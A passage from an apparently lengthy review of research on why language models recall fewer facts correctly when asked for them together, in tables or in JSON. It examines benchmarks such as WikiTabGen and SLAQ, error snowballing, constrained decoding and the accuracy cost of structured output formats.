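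Because the scoring is strict, the low percentages are weaker evidence of factual errors than they seem. An illustration in the paper shows a model's output with "European Junior" as the competition, "Birmingham" as the venue and "3rd" as the position, where the answer key has "European Junior Championships", "Birmingham, England" and "3". The illustration may abbreviate the names to save space, but under the rules as described, the competition would not match and the entire row would count as wrong. The lenient rule wouldn't change this, because it applies only after the software has paired the rows by their exact keys.

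Another test shows that some of the wrong cells did not come from missing knowledge. Berkovitch and colleagues gave the models the first row of each table as an example and left that row out of the scoring. With whole tables, the non-key F1 of Llama 3.1 405B rose from 19.2% to 25.2%, and that of GPT-4 Turbo from 13.0% to 17.4%. One row of Tiedtke's results doesn't show where she finished in the other nine competitions, but it does show that the position column takes a plain number and that a venue includes the country. Without the example, the models must have written some facts they knew in the wrong form, or misunderstood what a column should contain.

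The single-cell prompts also differ from ordinary short questions. Each one opens with "You are a retriever of facts", gives the description of the table, the names of all its columns and the key, and then asks for the value of one "attribute" in JSON. Simply asking where Tiedtke finished at the 1993 World Championships might get a better answer. All three methods use JSON, so the format can't easily explain the differences between them, but it could lower all the scores.

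A single-cell prompt is also not always the easiest way for a model to recall a fact. Llama 3.1 405B got many more cells right when it wrote the whole table than when it gave one cell at a time, so it had evidently stored some values that the single-cell prompts failed to retrieve. It may have learned them from the Wikipedia table itself, in which each row follows the last. Satriani and colleagues also observe that the surrounding table can help a model retrieve data. In their main experiment, Llama 3.1 70B had a cell F1 of 0.518 when it filled in tables by cell and 0.543 when it wrote them whole, although only the whole-table prompts included the conditions in the question. Working by cell used about 20 times as many tokens.

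### Missing facts and failed recall

WikiTabGen can't distinguish a fact that a model never learned from one that it has stored but fails to recall. Berkovitch and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, to zero, so they saw only the answer built from the most probable token at each step. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model's improbable answers can include the correct one, and that reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its occasional correct answers, can make that answer the usual reply. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) reports that supplying only the first token of the right answer corrects some errors. That token gives away part of the answer, but the finding still suggests that the model had stored something about it. In the extreme cases in *Inside-Out* (2025), a model failed to produce the correct answer in 1,000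 attempts yet ranked it above every wrong candidate.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tests storage separately from recall by giving models a Wikipedia passage that stops just before a fact and checking whether they can supply it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could do so for 95% to 98% of the facts. Yet when asked about each fact in four different ways, without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25% to 33% of them reliably. The newest models' storage rate was only a few percentage points lower for obscure facts than for popular ones, but their recall rate was often more than 25 points lower.

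Poor scores on obscure tables therefore don't prove that a model never saw the facts. But the models in the WikiTabGen experiments are older than GPT-5 and Gemini 3, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* finds that larger models improve mainly by storing more facts, so the smaller WikiTabGen models probably hadn't stored as many of them. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, so current models might gain more from single-cell requests than GPT-4 did.

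Failed recall of this kind differs from the composition explanation because it happens when the model has to produce only one fact. To measure how often the table itself causes the error, Berkovitch and colleagues would have had to compare the same cell across the three methods. They publish only total scores, which don't show whether a model corrected many cells like Maricopa's area in the single-cell test and got as many others wrong.

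## The same facts asked singly and together in prose

Berkovitch and colleagues always requested JSON, so WikiTabGen can't show whether a model would lose the same facts in ordinary prose. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked the same model for each fact twice, once in a separate question and once in a longer question about five facts. Nearly all the models got fewer facts right in the longer answer, so this kind of loss can occur without a table or JSON. Accuracy also appeared to fall from the first fact to the fifth, and one mistake appeared to lead to the next, but the choice of questions could explain much of both patterns.

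### Five facts about the Punic Wars

The benchmark, SLAQ, covers 600 topics from 15 categories of Wikipedia articles. Half are among the most viewed and half among the least viewed. OpenAI's o3-mini read each article and wrote five short questions with answers and one long question that requests all five facts. The researchers checked all 3,600 questions and answers by hand and found errors in 77.

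The study covered 16 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. The models were told to answer each short question in a single sentence, and to answer the long question clearly and concisely while covering everything in it. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each answer against the key. Any fact omitted from a long answer counted as wrong.

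One of the topics is the Punic Wars. The table gives its five facts and the marks that an imaginary model might receive, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Fact | Answer key | Alone | In the long answer | Signed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the First Punic War took place | 264 to 241 BCE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| How long the Punic Wars lasted | 43 years | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Which two powers fought | Rome and Carthage | 1 | 1 | 1 |
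| Carthage's renowned general in the second war | Hannibal Barca | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| What he crossed Italy with | War elephants | 1 | 0 | 0 |

SLAQ has four measures:

- *Short accuracy* ($F_S$) is the share of facts that the model gets right alone, here 4/5.
- *Long accuracy* ($F_L$) is the share it gets right in the long answer, here 3/5.
- *Alignment* is the share of facts with the same mark in both, whether right or wrong. Four of the five marks match, so it is 4/5.
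- *Signed alignment* is the average of the last column, which has 1 for a fact that is right both times, −1 for one that is wrong both times, and 0 for a mismatch. Here it is 2/5.

Alignment compares marks and not answers, so two different wrong dates count as a match. Signed alignment is meant to separate shared successes from shared errors, but it contains no information beyond the two accuracies. If $S_k$ and $L_k$ are the two marks for fact $k$, its signed score is always $S_k+L_k-1$, and therefore

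$$\text{signed alignment}=F_S+F_L-1.$$

In the example, that is 0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.4.

### Most facts get the same mark twice

Most models got between 30% and 50% of the facts right in each format, and larger models did only modestly better. Every model did better on short questions except the smallest Gemma and Llama models, which scored very low on both formats. Alignment was between 73% and 78% for nearly every model.

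Signed alignment was negative for every model, ranging from −0.01 to −0.51. By the formula above, this means only that shared errors outnumbered shared successes and that each model's average accuracy across the two formats was below 50%, although Obaid ul Islam and colleagues call it their most critical finding.

Suppose a model gets 45% of the facts right alone and 40% right in the long answer, with an alignment of 75%. These figures are within the reported ranges, and they divide the facts as follows:

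| | Right in the long answer | Wrong in the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 30% | 15% |
| Wrong alone | 10% | 45% |

The composition explanation applies only to the 15% of facts that resemble Maricopa's area. The model also gets the 45% wrong on the short questions, and it does better on the remaining 10% when it has to give several facts together.

Some of the mismatches are probably marking errors. As a marker, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with a human on 92.0% of short answers and 94.8% of facts in long ones. If its mistakes on short and long answers are unrelated, about 12% of the pairs that truly match would be marked as mismatches, and the observed mismatch rate is only 22% to 27%. Other mismatches may come from the change in wording, since a model can also give different answers to two phrasings of the same short question. SLAQ has no second phrasing of its short questions for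 comparison.

### Were the later facts harder anyway?

In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first requested fact to 30.1% for the fifth, or about five percentage points per position. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that the growing load of keeping track of several requests impairs the model's recall. Similarly, in the Italian squad test, GPT-4.1 recalled fewer surnames as Satriani and colleagues added columns.

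The decline could also occur if the fifth fact were harder than the first. The researchers don't report accuracy on the short questions by position, which would show whether it falls in the same way. They also kept the five facts in the order o3-mini wrote them, so the later facts may be harder. An article often begins with basic facts about its subject and moves on to details, and o3-mini may have done the same.

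Judging by the published figures, the first facts in the long answers are probably easier than average. Accuracy on them is 51.3%, higher than most models' overall accuracy on short questions. A growing load could explain why accuracy is lower on later facts, but not why it is higher on the first fact than on a typical fact asked alone.

The long question can also make a later fact harder by changing its wording. The short question about elephants asks what Hannibal crossed Italy with, whereas the long one asks what "he" crossed it with, just after asking for the general's name. A model that names the wrong general will probably get the next fact wrong too. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), small changes to the last words of a request greatly affected a model trained on facts written as plain statements. Its accuracy on capitals rose from 0.2% to 81.4% when a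 list request ended in "is" instead of a colon. An unrelated passage before the request had no such effect.

Models may also skip later requests. *REST* (2025) tests reasoning models on several problems in one prompt. It reports that accuracy is lower for later problems, partly because even strong models leave some unanswered. SLAQ counts omissions as errors but doesn't report how many there were.

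Length alone barely affected accuracy in a more controlled experiment with GPT-4o. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked the model for biographies of 183 people and checked each statement against Wikipedia and Google. The share of correct statements fell from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word ones. To test whether length caused the drop, they had GPT-4o write a section on each person's early life and then 200 words on their career. As the early-life section grew from 100 words to about 400, accuracy in the career section fell only from 92.50% to 92.26%.

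GPT-4o's accuracy did depend on how much it had to write about one subject. When it wrote 400 words on early life and, in a separate answer, 400 on career, 86.0% of its statements were correct. When it covered both subjects in each answer, with 200 words on each, 88.3% were correct. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model uses its most reliable facts first and then turns to less reliable ones. This is a form of the coverage explanation. It can't apply directly to SLAQ, where the question fixes the facts, but it shows how accuracy can decline through an answer because of the facts themselves rather than the effort of combining them.

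### Does one mistake cause the next?

The idea that one error in an answer can lead to others was already familiar. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that are hard to answer in one step. GPT-4 answered that 9,677 is not prime, giving the false justification that 13 × 745 = 9,677. In a new conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. Across three sets of 500 questions, on primes, US senators and airline routes, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false justifications as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

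These models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then had to justify that answer. Asking them to think step by step removed all the errors on the senator questions and many of the others. The remaining errors still tended to lead to more. But a list of separate facts requires less consistency, so a model that gives the wrong date for the First Punic War can still name the right general.

SLAQ's results look like the same effect in ordinary factual prose. A fact in the long answer was right 57% of the time after four right answers in a row, 30% of the time after a wrong answer, and 24% of the time after three wrong answers. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as momentum, with each success or failure making another more likely.

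However, the same pattern would appear if models simply knew more about some topics than others. Suppose a model knows 60% of the facts on half of the topics and 20% on the other half, and no answer influences any other. Four right answers in a row are then a strong sign that the topic is familiar, and the chance of a fifth is

$$\frac{0.6^5+0.2^5}{0.6^4+0.2^4}\approx 0.60.$$

The other probabilities follow in the same way, and they come out close to the reported ones:

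| What came before | Chance that the next fact is right: SLAQ | Chance that the next fact is right: example without momentum |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer | 30% | 33% |
| A right answer | 45% | 50% |
| Four right answers | 57% | 60% |
| Three wrong answers | 24% | 24% |

SLAQ deliberately combines famous and obscure topics, so differences of this size are plausible. The runs are therefore not evidence that one error causes another. The researchers could have tested this by checking whether the answers that follow an error are also wrong when the model is asked each question alone.

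To test directly whether one error leads to others, Zhao and colleagues introduced an error into the opening sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o continue the text. For example, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. In the second sentence, 91.5% of statements were correct, compared with 92.0% after the original opening. Over the whole continuation, 91.2% were correct, compared with 90.8%. A wrong birth date did not cause a run of errors, though a mistake with more consequences, such as the wrong profession, might have.

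They also measured how strongly errors cluster within each biography, which removes differences between well-known and obscure people. The correlation between errors in adjacent statements was about 0.1, and statements further apart showed no significant correlation. Some of that 0.1 may arise because their software splits sentences into separate facts, so a single invented event can count as two errors in a row.

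Newer evidence suggests a larger effect. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had open-weight models write long answers without reasoning first and used Claude to check their claims on the web. A claim was more likely to be unsupported when it followed another unsupported claim, by a factor that rose from 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter one. The factor remained above 1 when Chakrabarti included only answers with both supported and unsupported claims. This excludes topics on which a model got everything right or everything wrong, but the remaining topics can still differ in difficulty.

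Chakrabarti then intervened while the models were writing. Where a model's probabilities differed sharply from those of a stronger model, software lowered the probability of tokens on which the two disagreed unusually strongly. The share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. Changes in word choice can therefore prevent many later errors. But the stronger model kept influencing the text after the first error, so we can't tell from the improvement how many later errors the first one would have caused.

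### Checking a list one item at a time

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, asked Llama 65B to name people in a given profession born in a given city, such as politicians born in Boston. About 17% of the names were correct. When asked a separate question about each person it had listed, the model answered about 70% correctly.

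The gap between 17% and 70% can't measure the effect of combining facts in a list, because the two tasks require recall in opposite directions. To write the list, a model must start from a city and recall people, while to check it, the model starts from a person and recalls a city, which is usually easier. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that models fail more often in the harder direction, even when they have stored the fact and have to produce only one answer.

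In Chain-of-Verification, the model drafts an answer, writes separate questions to check it, answers them, and revises the draft. Dhuliawala and colleagues tried several ways of answering the questions. In the "joint" version, the model's context included the draft. In the "two-step" version, it included all the questions but not the draft. In the "factored" version, the model answered each question in a new prompt.

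On the lists, the share of correct names rose from 17% to 29% with the joint version, 36% with the two-step version and 32% with the factored one. Hiding the draft helped, probably because a model tends to repeat an earlier mistake when the draft is in its input. Most of the improvement came from deleting names. The two-step version cut the average number of wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of right ones from 0.59 to 0.38. In biographies, the best version raised the share of supported facts from 55.9% to 71.4% but lowered the average number of facts from 16.6 to 12.3.

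A model can therefore often catch its own errors by checking each fact separately. But in a table with fixed rows and columns, it can't improve its score by leaving out doubtful facts.

### Comparing the computations inside the model

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also studied whether a model uses the same internal parts to answer a short question and a long one. For each of four small Qwen models, they examined 30 facts that the model got right both times and 30 that it got right only once, for a total of 240 pairs of answers.

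They used ablation, which means switching off one part of a model to see what changes. The parts here were attention heads, which pass information between positions in the text, and the layers called MLPs, which process each position separately. For each token of an answer, the researchers set the output of one part to zero and measured the change in the token's logit, the score that determines its probability:

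$$\text{importance}=\frac{\text{original logit}-\text{logit after ablation}}{\text{original logit}}.$$

They then added parts in order of importance until the set reproduced at least 90% of the original logit. They compared the resulting sets for each token between the short and long answers.

The sets overlapped more when both answers were right. The number of parts in both sets, divided by the number in at least one, averaged 0.316 for these pairs and 0.272 for the mismatched ones. The parts' order of importance was also more similar. A simple statistical model using six such measures predicted whether a pair matched with 78% accuracy according to the paper's abstract, or 76% according to its detailed results, compared with 50% for guessing.

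This doesn't establish that a different internal route caused the errors. Two right answers usually contain the same name or date, while a right and a wrong answer contain different ones. A model may well use different parts to write "241" and "237", so the prediction could partly reflect the different words. The prediction also requires both answers, so it can't be used to warn someone about an error before the model has written the long one.

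### Earlier facts can help or hurt

Models get some facts right only in the long answer, which suggests that combining facts does not always make recall harder. Experiments on reasoning suggest why this might happen. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested models that can answer with or without reasoning first. Reasoning helped even with simple questions that require no intermediate steps, and the researchers found two causes.

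One reason reasoning helps models answer factual questions is the extra computation. Researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Its accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 26.2% with this filler and 20.6% without reasoning. On a set of simple questions about authors, spouses, manufacturers and music labels, it was 55.4% with the filler and 45.7% without reasoning. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length of the filler mattered, but on SimpleQA Verified the benefit declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

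The other cause is what the researchers call factual priming, in which recalling related facts makes the answer easier to recall. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers then switched reasoning off and supplied the facts from that list, except any that gave away the answer. The model again named Birendra. When they replaced the facts with filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

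Earlier facts in a paragraph or table row could help in the same way. This may be why Llama 3.1 405B did better with whole tables than with single cells in the WikiTabGen experiments. It is also a reason to let a model reason before it answers in a fixed format.

The benefit depends on the earlier facts being right. Gekhman and colleagues used a search engine to check the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning. On SimpleQA Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all of these facts were correct and 26.4% when at least one was invented. On the other set of questions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

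Hard questions may produce both invented facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. They plotted accuracy after invented facts against accuracy after correct ones, and the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86. A slope below 1 suggests that invented facts lower accuracy somewhat. But some questions had as few as ten attempts of each kind, and random variation in such small samples also lowers the slope. The effect of the invented facts themselves is probably much smaller than the gap between 71.1% and 32.2%.

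### Batches of unrelated questions

An October 2026 experiment found that combining simple factual questions in one prompt did not reduce accuracy. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) had models answer several independent questions in order. One of their test sets, OneWordQA, consists of factual questions with a one-word or numerical answer. Qwen3 8B got 92.0% right with six questions at a time and 91.7% with one at a time. Five other models also did at least as well with six questions, and one of them improved from 78.0% to 84.0%.

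The seventh model's score fell from 81.5% to 28.6%. It often failed to give its answers in the required format, so the scoring software could not read them. This is an extreme example of how scoring problems can make a model look less accurate, and it occurred in an experiment without a table.

By contrast, accuracy fell on questions that need long reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, eight models lost an average of 10.5 percentage points when they answered six questions at a time. Claude Opus 5 lost about seven points when it answered ten at a time, even on questions it had answered correctly in all three separate attempts.

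Li and colleagues attribute the loss to shorter reasoning. When a model answers $k$ questions in one batch, its reasoning on each shrinks to roughly $k^{-0.54}$ of the usual length, where the exponent is the median across their models and test sets. With six questions, that is about 38%. Models can still answer easy questions correctly after such a cut because they normally reason about them for longer than necessary.

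OneWordQA differs from SLAQ in several ways that could explain the conflicting results. Its questions are unrelated and keep their own wording. They are also easier: most models get more than 90% right, compared with 30% to 50% for most models on SLAQ. The filler experiment suggests that additional tokens help models recall difficult facts, so models may recall these facts less accurately when a batch leaves less reasoning for each. Batching hard factual questions in random order, without changing their wording, would test this.

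## The same task answered in prose and in JSON

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found that models lose facts even in ordinary prose, so the loss doesn't depend on JSON. JSON could still add to it, as the format-burden explanation predicts. Researchers test this by having a model answer the same problem in prose and in JSON. Most of these tests use mathematics and logic problems, where asking for JSON often lowers the accuracy of smaller and older models, mainly because it shortens or displaces their written reasoning. Blocking tokens that would make the JSON invalid usually does much less harm. There is little evidence on how JSON affects factual recall.

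### An early experiment and the objection to its prompts

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared prose answers with JSON answers obtained in two ways. In one, the prompt told the model to reply in JSON, with separate fields for its reasoning and its answer. In the other, they switched on JSON mode, a setting that makes the provider's software produce valid JSON. They used nine versions of each prompt to average out the effects of wording.

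Three of their tasks show how much the results varied. Last Letter asks for the last letters of four names, joined together. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. DDXPlus asks for a diagnosis, chosen from 49 diseases, for a described patient. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Task | Prose | JSON by instruction | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Last Letter | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
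| GPT-3.5 Turbo | GSM8K | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | DDXPlus | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Last Letter | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | GSM8K | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | DDXPlus | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Last Letter | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | DDXPlus | 12.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 1.8% in JSON mode because all of its replies put the answer field before the reasoning field. A model writes one token at a time, so reasoning that comes after the answer can't improve it. The score therefore shows how badly GPT-3.5 Turbo does on Last Letter without reasoning first, and it is little evidence of how much JSON syntax itself lowers accuracy.

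Some of the other losses come from unreadable output. Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5% on GSM8K in prose and 23.4% when the prompt specified the JSON fields, but the software could not parse 60% of its JSON replies on that task. When the prompt asked for JSON without specifying fields, it scored 87.0%.

On DDXPlus, all three models in the table did better in JSON, and Gemini 1.5 Flash doubled its score in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format helped with classification by limiting the possible answers. They also note that distracting material in a prose reply can make the chosen answer harder to extract.

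Will Kurt objected in *Say What You Mean* that the prose and JSON prompts were too different to compare. One JSON-mode prompt for Llama 3 8B contained the instruction that the model "must use the tool" but did not describe a tool, mention JSON or name the fields. Kurt works for .txt, which makes Outlines, a software library for constrained decoding.

Kurt wrote a new prompt that described the fields and included a worked example. With this prompt, Llama 3 8B answered 73% of the Last Letter questions correctly in JSON without constrained decoding and 77% with it, a difference of six answers out of 150. The best prose result in his detailed comparison was 68%, but it came from a different prompt, so the fair comparison is between the two JSON results. He also reran GSM8K and a third task, tracking swapped objects. Constrained decoding scored one point higher on GSM8K and three points higher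 on the third task.

These gains are too small to establish that structure improves reasoning, and .txt has a commercial interest in the result. But they show that, with a suitable prompt, Llama 3 8B could do these tasks about as well in JSON as in prose.

### How blocking tokens shifts probability

Constrained decoding changes the probabilities at each step of writing. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, then scales up the others so that they add up to 1 again. For a request $x$ and the tokens $y_{<t}$ written so far, the new probability of an allowed token $y_t$ is

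$$P_C(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})=\frac{P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{Z_t},$$

where $Z_t$ is the total probability that the model originally gave to the allowed tokens.

Suppose a model is about to write Maricopa County's area and gives a probability above zero to only three tokens. The schema requires a number, so the software blocks "about". The allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.5, so each of them doubles:

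| Next token | Before blocking | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| about | 0.5 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The 9 is still one and a half times as likely as the 8. But the model might also have gone on to write a 9 after "about". If it would do so nine times in ten, and write an 8 otherwise, the chance that its prose answer gives a figure beginning with 9 is

$$0.3+0.5\times 0.9=0.75.$$

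Blocking "about" lowers this chance to 0.6. If the model were equally likely to write a 9 or an 8 after "about", the chance in prose would be 0.55, and blocking would raise it to 0.6. Blocking can therefore raise or lower accuracy. If the software blocked "unknown" instead, it would replace every refusal with a figure, which is how a required field can lead to fabrication.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that blocking can't lower the probability of the correct answer under certain conditions. The prompt and the model's reasoning must stay the same, and the correct answer must fit the schema. The probability of writing that exact answer $y^*$ is then

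$$P_C(y^* \mid x)=\frac{P(y^* \mid x)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}.$$

Each $Z_t$ is at most 1, so dividing by them never lowers the probability. In the example, the probability of starting with a bare 9 rises from 0.3 to 0.6.

In the proof, an answer is correct only if it has the required form. "About 9,224" therefore counts as an error, though a reader would accept it, which is why the proof doesn't capture the drop from 0.75 to 0.6. The proof also doesn't cover cases where the schema changes the reasoning.

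Nguyen and colleagues tested the claim by having models reason in prose and then extracting the answers with and without constrained decoding. On Last Letter, blocking raised the accuracy of all six Qwen models in this comparison, by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points for plain-text answers and 1.1 to 2.7 for JSON.

Part of the gain came from information in the schema, which required exactly four letters. Across the experiments, rules about which answers were possible helped more consistently than rules about syntax. A schema for a factual table could require a four-digit year or the name of one of the 50 states. That would exclude some impossible values, but a model could still choose the wrong state.

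### Most of the loss comes before any blocking

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to separate the effect of requesting a format from that of constrained decoding. It covers ten models, six of them open-weight, tested with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The reasoning problems came from MATH-500 (competition mathematics), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) and GPQA-Diamond. Each format had a field or section for reasoning before the one for the answer, so the models could still work through the problem first.

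For the open-weight models, Lee and colleagues made 144 comparisons between structured answers and prose, covering every combination of model, task and format, with and without constrained decoding. The structured answers were significantly less accurate in 72 comparisons and significantly more accurate in four. Every open-weight model lost accuracy on average across tasks and formats. Qwen3 32B, for example, scored 67.1% in prose and lost 5.8 points when asked for a structured format, or 8.0 points when constrained decoding enforced it.

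To find the source of the loss, they gave the models identical format instructions with constrained decoding on or off. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a significant effect. In 36 of these, the effect appeared when the prompt asked for the format, even with constrained decoding off. The other three showed a loss from constrained decoding alone. On average, asking for the format lowered scores by 3.9 points, and constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6.

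Several research groups have designed decoders that reduce the distortion caused by checking one token at a time. If blocking tokens accounts for only 1.6 points of the loss, better decoders can't recover much of it. Adding examples and an explicit description of the format to the prompt didn't remove most of the loss either.

This doesn't fully agree with the finding by Nguyen and colleagues that blocking helps. The two groups score answers differently. Nguyen and colleagues mark a correct answer wrong if the software can't extract it, so constrained decoding can raise the score by making answers readable. Lee and colleagues accept a correct answer even if its layout is broken. In their tests, constrained decoding raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Their models also wrote their reasoning inside the format, so blocking could affect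 the reasoning, which the proof treats as fixed.

Asking for structured answers may lower accuracy mainly by changing how much the models write. Lee and colleagues found that 71% of structured answers were shorter than the prose answers to the same questions. Models were most likely to answer a question correctly in prose but incorrectly in the structured format when the two answers differed greatly in length. Li and colleagues similarly attributed the drop in accuracy on batches of hard questions to shorter reasoning.

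Overall, about 24% of the answers that were right in prose became wrong when the prompt asked for a format. That figure overstates the effect of the format, because the models chose their tokens partly at random and answered each question only once in each condition. Some correct answers would probably have become wrong even if the models had answered in prose again.

The initial scoring also exaggerated the loss on MATH-500. Lee and colleagues used software that extracted each answer and compared it with the key. It marked "10%" wrong where the key had "10", and "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" wrong where the key had "3,5,7". It made such mistakes more often with structured answers. When a language model judged whether the answers were equivalent, the average loss fell from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the apparent loss had come from the scorer.

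### Long schemas and cut-off answers

In *The Format Tax*, the prose prompts contained only the task, while the others also described the format. Part of the loss could therefore come from longer instructions. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested this by adding a longer prose prompt. The short prose prompt (82 characters) told the model to think step by step. The JSON prompt (1,774 characters) required fields for understanding the problem, listing known values, choosing an approach, solving the problem in steps with checks, and giving the answer. The longer prose prompt (1,280 characters) asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose.

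These are the percentages of correct answers to 100 of the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Short prose prompt | Detailed prose prompt | Detailed JSON prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Haiku lost eight points with the longer prose instructions and another 28 with JSON, so the length of the prompt can't explain most of its drop, but the length of its answers can. Fan limited answers to 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON answers reached that limit. Of the 49 answers cut off, 45 were wrong. Haiku scored 81.7% with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 84.0% with a limit of 8,192, the latter within five points of its score with the short prose prompt.

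Most of the fall from 88.7% to 52.5% therefore happened because the JSON took up too much space. The same problem can affect factual tables, and it may be why GPT-4.1 lost surnames in the Italian squad test.

GPT-4o mini's loss has a different cause. None of its answers reached the limit, and quadrupling the limit raised its score only from 34% to 36%. Fan attributes the loss to the model's limited capacity, which is divided between the mathematics and keeping track of brackets, field order and quotation marks. The scores fit this explanation, but Fan did not examine what happens inside the models. The many required fields could also have led GPT-4o mini to use a worse method for solving the problems.

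With a simple schema of one reasoning field and an answer, all three models in the next table did about as well as in prose, or better. GPT-4o mini lost 12 points when the schema asked for separate steps, and all three did much worse with the full schema:

| Model | Short prose prompt | Answer field only | One reasoning field and an answer | Separate steps and an answer | Full schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
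| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 89.7 | 90.3 | 86.0 | 55.3 |
| GPT-4o | 56.3 | 17.0 | 58.7 | 54.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0 | 53.7 | 58.3 | 47.1 | 36.3 |

GPT-4o scored 17.0% when the JSON had only an answer field and 58.7% when it also had a reasoning field. As in the JSON-mode experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the score was lower because the model didn't write out its reasoning. A short schema can therefore reduce scores more than a longer one if it leads the model to skip that step.

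The same can happen with function calling, in which a model replies by filling in the inputs of a software function. When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to reply with a function call, the model wrote almost no reasoning, and its accuracy on these problems fell from 60% to 10%.

### Newer and stronger models

Recent closed models lost little or no accuracy in most of the tests by Lee and colleagues. When the researchers requested a format in the prompt without constraining decoding, average accuracy rose by 1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 points for both Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. It fell by 5.2 points for the older GPT-5 nano. Much of the gain for Grok and GPT-5.4 nano came from logic puzzles, where the required fields seem to have led the models to work more systematically.

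The same model, Haiku 4.5, lost 36 points in Fan's main experiment. The results are compatible because Lee and colleagues used a simple schema and allowed 8,192 tokens. Haiku also did well in Fan's test when the JSON had only one reasoning field and an answer field.

Constrained decoding can still fail badly. GPT-5.4 nano scored 88.9% on MATH-500 in prose but lost 59 points when the software enforced an XML format. It wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer should have been. With enforced JSON, its accuracy rose by 2.2 points. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the model mainly for structured output in JSON.

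Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) at American Express found similarly small effects with GPT-4o in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*. They converted the same prompt template into prose and the data formats JSON, XML and YAML. They used eight reasoning tasks and varied the role the prompt assigned to the model. In 43 of 48 scenarios, they found no causal effect of the format.

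The 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons (eight tasks with three formats each), each judged at two thresholds of statistical significance. At the usual 5% threshold, two comparisons showed an effect, and chance alone would produce about one. Accuracy on Last Letter rose from 94.0% in prose to 97.7% in YAML, while accuracy at tracking shuffled objects fell from 99.2% in prose to 96.5% in JSON.

A non-significant result doesn't prove that a format has no effect. GPT-4o was already close to perfect on several of these tasks, which left little room to detect a difference. In the tests on smaller models, Yuan and colleagues found an effect in seven of 24 scenarios. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, was consistently unaffected.

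Fan found signs that stronger models also lose accuracy when they answer in JSON, on problems that are hard for them. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% on a set of competition mathematics problems in prose and 91.0% in JSON, but the difference is seven problems out of 133 and could be due to chance. When the model could use extended thinking before writing the JSON, it scored 94.7%.

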